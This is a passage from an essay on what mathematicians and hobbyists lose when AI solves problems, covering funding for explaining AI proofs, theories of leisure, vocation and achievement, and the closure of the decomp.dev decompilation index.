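Young mathematicians in the MIT survey asked who would fund many of them for years to explain what machines had already proved. Some suspected that this kind of work appeals mainly to professors with permanent jobs and to AI companies.

The largest response so far is a $15 million effort that the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of mathematics, launched with OpenAI and Anthropic on 15 October. OpenAI is giving $5 million, plus models and computing power. Anthropic's $5 million includes money, computing power and access to Claude. The foundation manages the grants, which pay for workshops, conferences and checking AI results. It has also invited applications from institutes that combine mathematics and AI. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash,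 OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents OpenAI's share as a reaction to mathematicians' anger.

Commenters on Tao's blog replied that the $15 million would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs. They also complained that most of it would go on checking AI results and learning the tools, which would help the companies but do nothing about long-term jobs or how universities judge young people. Their estimate of the number of postdocs is reasonable. At $150,000 a year each, including benefits and overheads, $15 million would fund 50 two-year posts. Even at the bare $40,000 salary that one survey respondent mentioned, it would fund about 190, fewer than the 268 people who answered the survey. The real number would be lower because part of the money is for computing and software.

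The sum is also small compared with the work. If one person needed six months to understand and write up each of the roughly 234 problems that OpenAI listed as fully solved in October, that single release would take 117 person-years, more than the whole programme could fund. Nobody has offered to pay for most of this work.

Collas reports that AI companies paid mathematicians to write new explanations because training on published papers and online forums had worked less well than the companies hoped. Careful exposition therefore has a market value, but the companies are buying it to build models that will write such explanations themselves.

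### Whether young mathematicians would do it

More than half of the survey's respondents said they would rather leave if research consisted only of digesting and explaining AI proofs. This is a stronger objection than the lack of money, because it would remain even with generous funding. Translators already do similar work when they correct machine drafts, and on average they dislike it.

Yet the same respondents had ranked understanding and beauty above solving problems as reasons for choosing mathematics, so digestion should suit many of them. A person who spent two years working through the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would learn a great deal of number theory and might find a more beautiful argument. DeepTech, by contrast, takes the ranking as evidence that digestion would remove what drew young people to the subject.

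The ranking is consistent with both readings because it does not show how people expect to reach understanding. Chu argues that mathematicians understand more when they do the work themselves, and that they usually read other people's proofs in the hope of writing their own. She compares digesting proofs full-time to refereeing, the unpaid checking of other people's papers, which few mathematicians consider the best part of their job. Still, she thinks explaining proofs, teaching and looking after the community could together make a real profession.

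The survey question also described an extreme case, in which only digestion remained. Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom combined digestion with their own research when they simplified one of OpenAI's August proofs and built on it. People who would leave a job of pure digestion might accept that mixture, and a later survey could ask how much digestion they would tolerate. Some people who say they would leave might also stay, because leaving is harder than saying so.

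Respondents' other worry was that AI would soon digest proofs as well. Barak comes close to expecting this, since he is confident that people will keep up with AI because it will compress its findings into legible abstractions. If so, people could still understand mathematics, but nobody would need to hire mathematicians to explain it.

Chu points out that AI by definition cannot do one part of digestion, because a machine cannot understand a proof on a person's behalf. But a mathematician's understanding is worth paying for only if it benefits other people, which it does most clearly through teaching. Universities already pay many mathematicians to teach, so teaching could support a good deal of digestion. Chu has asked whether reading AI-generated mathematics full-time sounds like a profession or a hobby, and for someone without students it would be hard to call it a profession.

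## Hobby and vocation when machines do the work better

A mathematician whom no university will pay can still do mathematics in the evenings, just as many people write free software or play chess unpaid. How much people who love their work have to fear from AI therefore depends on what they lose when their livelihood becomes a hobby.

### Serious leisure and Weber's vocation

The sociologist Robert Stebbins, who introduced the term serious leisure in 1982, uses it for amateur, hobbyist or volunteer activities so absorbing that people make a kind of career out of acquiring the skills, knowledge and experience they require. He contrasts it with casual leisure, such as watching television, which gives immediate but fairly short-lived pleasure. In *Leisure Reflections, No. 62*, he applies the framework to amateurs who take part in scientific research. Serious leisure can therefore supply much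 of what people like about skilled work, including the feeling of getting better at something difficult.

A vocation requires more of a person than a hobby does. In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich, the German sociologist Max Weber (1919) said that scientists have to care about a narrow question as if the fate of their soul depended on it, and that anyone without this passion should do something else. He said they also have to accept that their results will be out of date in ten, twenty or fifty years. Unlike a great painting, which never goes out of date, a good scientific result raises new questions that lead others to surpass it. Weber thought that scientists could not work without hoping that others would get further than they had.

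The scientists Weber described accepted that others would overtake them, but they contributed something before that happened. AI may do more than speed this up, because a doctoral student whose problem it solves first may have nothing for anyone to build on. But mathematicians can still build on what AI finds. At the July congress in Philadelphia, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a week after AI solved the unit distance problem, people used the same ideas to settle another question, the sum-product problem (Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026)).

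### Why little need be lost

John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) is the classic argument that people could live well without having to work much. He predicted that living standards in the richer countries would rise four- to eightfold in a century, which requires growth of only 1.4% to 2.1% a year. People would then work perhaps 15 hours a week, mainly out of habit, and their lasting problem would be how "to live wisely and agreeably and well".

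Keynes made fun of "purposive" people, who care more about the distant results of what they do than about doing it. Such a man, he wrote, loves his cat's kittens rather than his cat, and really only the kittens' kittens. Weber's scientist is purposive because he values his work for what others will later do with it. If Keynes was right, people who learn number theory because they enjoy it have a healthier attitude, and AI doesn't threaten that attitude.

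Keynes also viewed the age of leisure with "dread", because people had spent so long learning to strive instead of to enjoy. He thought most of the rich of his day, who had incomes but no duties, had failed to make good use of their freedom.

The philosopher Bernard Suits explained how people can strive for a result they don't need. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers want the ball in the hole and could carry it there by hand, but they accept a rule against this because without the rule there would be no game. By this definition, a mathematician who proves a known theorem without looking up the proof is playing a game. An AI that knows the proof doesn't spoil that game, just as being able to carry the ball doesn't spoil golf.

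Suits imagined a future in which machines met every need and people spent their lives on games, including some that looked just like building houses or doing science. His main character foresees how this future might fail. People would decide that a life of games is not worth living, so they would start to pretend that hand-built houses are better than machine-made ones and that solved scientific problems need solving again.

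Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world where technology does everything better than people, including many of the things they do in their spare time. Bostrom suggests that people could set themselves artificial purposes, goals that by definition only their own effort can meet. For example, a helicopter is no help to someone who wants to climb a mountain on foot. Purposes can also come from other people. If someone wants a poem written by a friend, a better one by a machine is no substitute. Mathematicians would also still have reasons to work if they wanted explanations from one another.

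### The achievement gap

In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued that automation endangers achievement, which people want from work in addition to pay. They claim that work is meaningful partly because people achieve things through it. In their view, an achievement is greater when the result is more valuable, when it came from more than luck, when it took time, effort or training, and when the person did it voluntarily.

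Automation has little effect on the last condition but weakens the other three. If a machine produces the result, people can no longer say they brought it about. Those who still have jobs may look after the machine or carry out its instructions, and these tasks are usually less valuable and less demanding than the ones it took over. The result is the achievement gap, in which a workplace may produce more than before but fewer people can regard any of its output as their own achievement.

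People who direct machines keep more of the credit. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic guided Claude for many weeks to the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November, so he can fairly claim some of the credit. But Danaher and Nyholm expect only a small elite to have such jobs, and doubt how much credit even that elite deserves. For example, AlphaGo's programmers built a program that beat Lee Sedol but did not think of its moves.

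Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that Danaher and Nyholm's claim is ambiguous. It could mean the weak claim that automation may open some achievement gaps, or the strong claim that people lose opportunities for achievement on balance. The weak claim is easy to accept, since anyone whose job disappears loses the achievements that came with it. To establish the strong claim, Danaher and Nyholm would have to weigh these losses against new achievements, such as the projects that Anthropic's engineers now attempt outside their speciality. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* agrees that automation threatens achievement at work but holds that the idea of a gap rests on several ambiguities.

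Danaher and Nyholm suggested that people might look for achievement in hobbies, sport and art instead. Unlike Suits, they hold that people cannot earn more praise just by making a task arbitrarily harder. All the obstacles in Suits's games are unnecessary, so a strict reading of this view would mean that games offer no achievement. But Danaher and Nyholm accept that Lee's victories showed admirable qualities, although winning at Go has no value outside the game. The two views are compatible if an obstacle counts towards achievement when overcoming it takes a skill worth admiring. Proving a theorem unaided meets this test, but copying out a book by hand to avoid using a printer probably doesn't.

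### Whether someone needs the result

People with a vocation often want their work to be needed as well as admired. Person (2026), in *All My Hobbies Are Getting Slopped Up, And It’s Exhausting*, praises programmers who write free software because nothing adequate exists, and then spend much of their lives maintaining it for strangers. If anyone can get the same program from an AI in an afternoon, these programmers can still write theirs, but other people no longer need it. Games cannot replace this sense of being needed, because a game's obstacles are unnecessary by definition.

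Pure mathematics is a hard case because few people outside the subject ever needed most of its results. Kontorovich told the Philadelphia audience that theorems are of value only to mathematicians. Weber similarly argued that science assumes its results are "worth being known" but cannot prove it. Mathematicians' audience was mostly one another, so they could keep it if they still wanted to read and hear each other's work. Translators and programmers, whose customers want the finished product, have less control over whether anyone still needs them.

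### Solving a problem when the answer is one query away

People work hard on problems that others have already solved. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, school students spend nine hours over two days on six problems whose answers the organisers know. Kontorovich says he can now get a perfect score by pressing a button. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, values the contest because it encourages millions of children to sharpen their minds. He finds it exciting when a student answers a question for the first time, even if many machines have already answered it, because the student has learned how to think.

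An Olympiad contestant, however, cannot ask an AI during the exam, and the exam soon ends. Someone working alone on a hard problem for a year has to decide every day not to look up the answer. If there is a 1% chance each day that they give in, they will finish a one-day puzzle unaided 99% of the time, a 30-day problem about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰), and a 300-day problem only about 5% of the time. A temptation too weak to matter for a short puzzle could therefore prevent almost anyone from doing research without AI as a private game.

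Competition rules remove the temptation for Go players to use AI, and a group of mathematicians could agree on similar rules. Such rules are hard to keep when the answer is valuable to someone outside the group, as the research group in the MIT survey found when its visitor sent in an AI-generated proof.

An unsolved problem also offers rewards that a solved one lacks. Whoever solves it is the first person to know the answer, and others may use the result. Kirov mentions in *Three Cultures of Math* that solvers get their names attached to the problem, which is "a small version of immortality". Mathematicians can look for questions that nobody has asked a machine, and Kontorovich points out that they invent questions and definitions all the time. But once they share a good question, anyone can put it to an AI. They would have to enjoy finding questions as much as they used to enjoy answering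 them.

People can choose to keep doing difficult work themselves, but they can't choose whether others do it with them. In *Why AI is bad for mathematics*, Polak (2025) remembers the "great joy" that graduate students took in explaining difficult steps in proofs to one another. Polak expects future students to ask an AI instead because it is easier, and the sense of community to dissolve. A student who still preferred asking people would then find few who were used to being asked.

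### What happened to decomp.dev

Matching decompilation, a hobby, became a test of these ideas in October 2026. Companies sell video games as machine code, which people can hardly read. Hobbyists write readable source code that compiles into exactly the same machine code. A moderately sized game used to take a group of active contributors years. Luke Street, an amateur known online as Encounter, created decomp.dev in 2024 to list these projects and show their progress. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* describes a percentage meter that rose as volunteers matched each function of the original game.

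On 15 October Street announced that he was winding the site down. Koebler's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) quotes him as saying that the meter had been "a fun way to stay motivated" when every fraction of a percent took real effort, but had since become "a hollow numbers game" in which some people used AI computing power to push the figure up. AI suits this work because a computer can check the result against the original game, much as Lean checks a proof. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) lists GoldenEye, Halo and Photoshop among the programs that people are now decompiling with AI. In early 2026 AI models still needed a lot of correction because they often wrote code that matched the original but that the original developers could not plausibly have written, though later models improved.

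Nobody made the hobbyists use AI, so they could have carried on as before if all they needed was an obstacle they had chosen themselves. The trouble came from outsiders. Some copied the unfinished code that the projects had published so that others could help, had an AI finish it, and released the result. Others rushed out barely working PC versions. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes Street as saying that the copies, which he calls "hostile forks", were "tearing apart our community fabric". He also complained that many people now use the word decompilation for any PC version of a game, when the hobbyists' main aim was to understand how the games worked.

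Some headlines overstated the closure. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, Street switched off the main index and stopped accepting new projects, but the site still tracks existing ones and keeps their history. He did not blame AI itself, which he thinks can speed up the work considerably with good guidance and review, and he said the new attention had also brought sincere contributors. He ran the site alone and had no energy to define good decompilation and enforce that standard across hundreds of projects. His decision therefore partly reflects one volunteer's fatigue, and nobody has counted how many hobbyists gave up.

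AI affects people in the hobby differently depending on why they took it up. Koebler mentions players looking for glitches that help them finish a game faster, fans who want to run or modify old games on new machines, archivists trying to recover lost code, and people who just like the challenge. Most of them wanted the result, and AI gives it to them sooner. Those who enjoyed the challenge, or the slow work of understanding a game together, lost something even though nobody had ever paid them.

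Danaher and Nyholm warned that automation could open achievement gaps outside the workplace too, and decomp.dev is a good example. Person writes that it has become hard to tell people who care about their software from people who never checked it, though he admits he may be romanticising unpaid work that can turn developers into "janitors".

### Why woodworking survived

People still make tables at home, although factories overtook cabinetmakers long ago and a table from a shop often costs less than the wood and time a hobbyist puts into one. Few hobbyists seem to enjoy woodworking less because furniture factories exist.

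Woodworking differs from decompiling games or proving conjectures partly in what it produces. People can still make a table for their own kitchen when factories make tables too, whereas a game needs decompiling only once and a conjecture needs proving only once. Weber's distinction between art and science applies, because a well-made table, like a painting, does not go out of date when someone makes another. Woodworkers also own what they are working on, so nobody else can finish their table overnight. Beginners can make something useful within weeks.

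Woodworking is a favourable example, however, because people notice the crafts that survived. People once did long calculations by hand for a living, but hardly anyone took that up as a hobby after electronic computers replaced them. Crafts seem to survive when the process is pleasant and the result is personal. Even a craft that survives may support few professionals. Danaher and Nyholm imagine a furniture factory where machines make the tables and workers add carvings of their own design, which some customers would pay extra for. But this would employ far fewer people than making furniture by hand once did.

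Some mathematics is more like woodworking than decompilation, because a clearer proof of an old theorem is a new object, and so is a lecture that makes a difficult idea easy. Vakil thinks that Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical puzzles for the public, probably did more through storytelling to advance mathematics than most people have. An amateur could do this kind of work without being the first to prove anything.

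### Contest, art or understanding

Mathematicians value different things in their subject, so they disagree about what they would lose to AI. Kirov, who does mathematics as a hobby, distinguishes mathematics as a sport, as an economic activity and as an art. Those who treat mathematics as a sport want to solve the problem first, and for them AI is "the ultimate doping", which nobody can ban. Kirov thinks this competitive culture has no future. That is probably right for open problems, where a finished proof doesn't show who or what found it, but too pessimistic for supervised contests such as the Olympiad.

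Funding for mathematics depends mainly on the claim that it is useful. Kirov therefore thinks the most serious risk to the profession is that engineers and financial analysts may now take their questions directly to AI. The enjoyment of mathematical beauty should survive best. Kirov is glad to have AI as a knowledgeable teacher, available at any hour even for stupid questions, but adds that "it's easier to be optimistic when your career doesn't ride on it".

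Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study, who was also on the Philadelphia panel, said it was unhelpful to see mathematics as a competition. He sees it as closer to storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. He most enjoys developing an intuition for what is true, which usually happens long before he has filled in the details. Vakil argued that mathematicians had always valued understanding, as Thurston did, and had used other things as proxies for it.

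These accounts seem incomplete, because some people who love mathematics for its own sake are also discouraged. Panidapu, a student who grew up going to mathematics camps, writes in the spring 2026 essay *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* that many friends, now in their early twenties, were "disheartened and torn" about a subject they had taken up for fun. Panidapu writes that most people love mathematics for the long struggle with a problem, and that they are losing the privilege of solving problems as well as the prestige. These students apparently found it hard to separate the beauty they enjoyed from the struggle and from the friends who shared it.

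Understanding may also depend on effort. Weber warned researchers against handing all their calculations to "mechanical assistants", because ideas about what the numbers mean come to people who have worked through them. A mathematician who enjoys understanding may therefore still have to do work that a machine could do faster.

### The cost of becoming an amateur mathematician

Even if people enjoyed mathematics just as much as a hobby, few hobbyists would have time to get good at it. Reaching research level takes about ten years of full-time study, roughly four as an undergraduate, five as a doctoral student and at least one in a first postdoc. At 40 hours a week for 48 weeks a year, that is 19,200 hours. Someone who studied for 8 hours a week alongside another job would need 50 years.

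Universities have made the ten years possible by paying doctoral students, postdocs and the professors who teach them. Panidapu describes starting research with a mentor who suggested a problem a student could solve, and needing a lot of guidance from a mentor to write up a result. Mentors can give this much help partly because teaching is their job. If departments shrink, amateurs will lose these teachers too. Vakil fears that universities could cut graduate programmes severely, and he thinks some people already use AI as a pretext for cutting science.

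AI could replace some of this teaching. If an AI tutor halved the hours needed, the part-time student would reach research level in 25 years instead of 50. Weber believed that many of the best ideas in science came from amateurs, but that they usually lacked a reliable method for judging and developing an idea. AI might help with this too. A retired engineer with a promising conjecture can now ask an AI to test it, look for a proof and check the proof in Lean. The result might be correct and useful even if the engineer did not fully understand it. But amateurs who want the understanding that Venkatesh and Vakil describe still have to spend the hours learning.

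With the 15-hour week Keynes predicted, someone who now works 40 hours would have 25 more hours a week for study, or 1,200 a year, and could reach research level in 16 years. But the short week never came. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, a commentary on Keynes's essay, says that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that most of the productivity gains since then have gone to the well-off. If AI's gains go the same way, few people will be able to study mathematics seriously without a salary for it. Weber described a similar problem in the Germany of his day, where young scholars started with no income except their students' lecture fees, and an academic career was a great gamble for anyone without money of their own.
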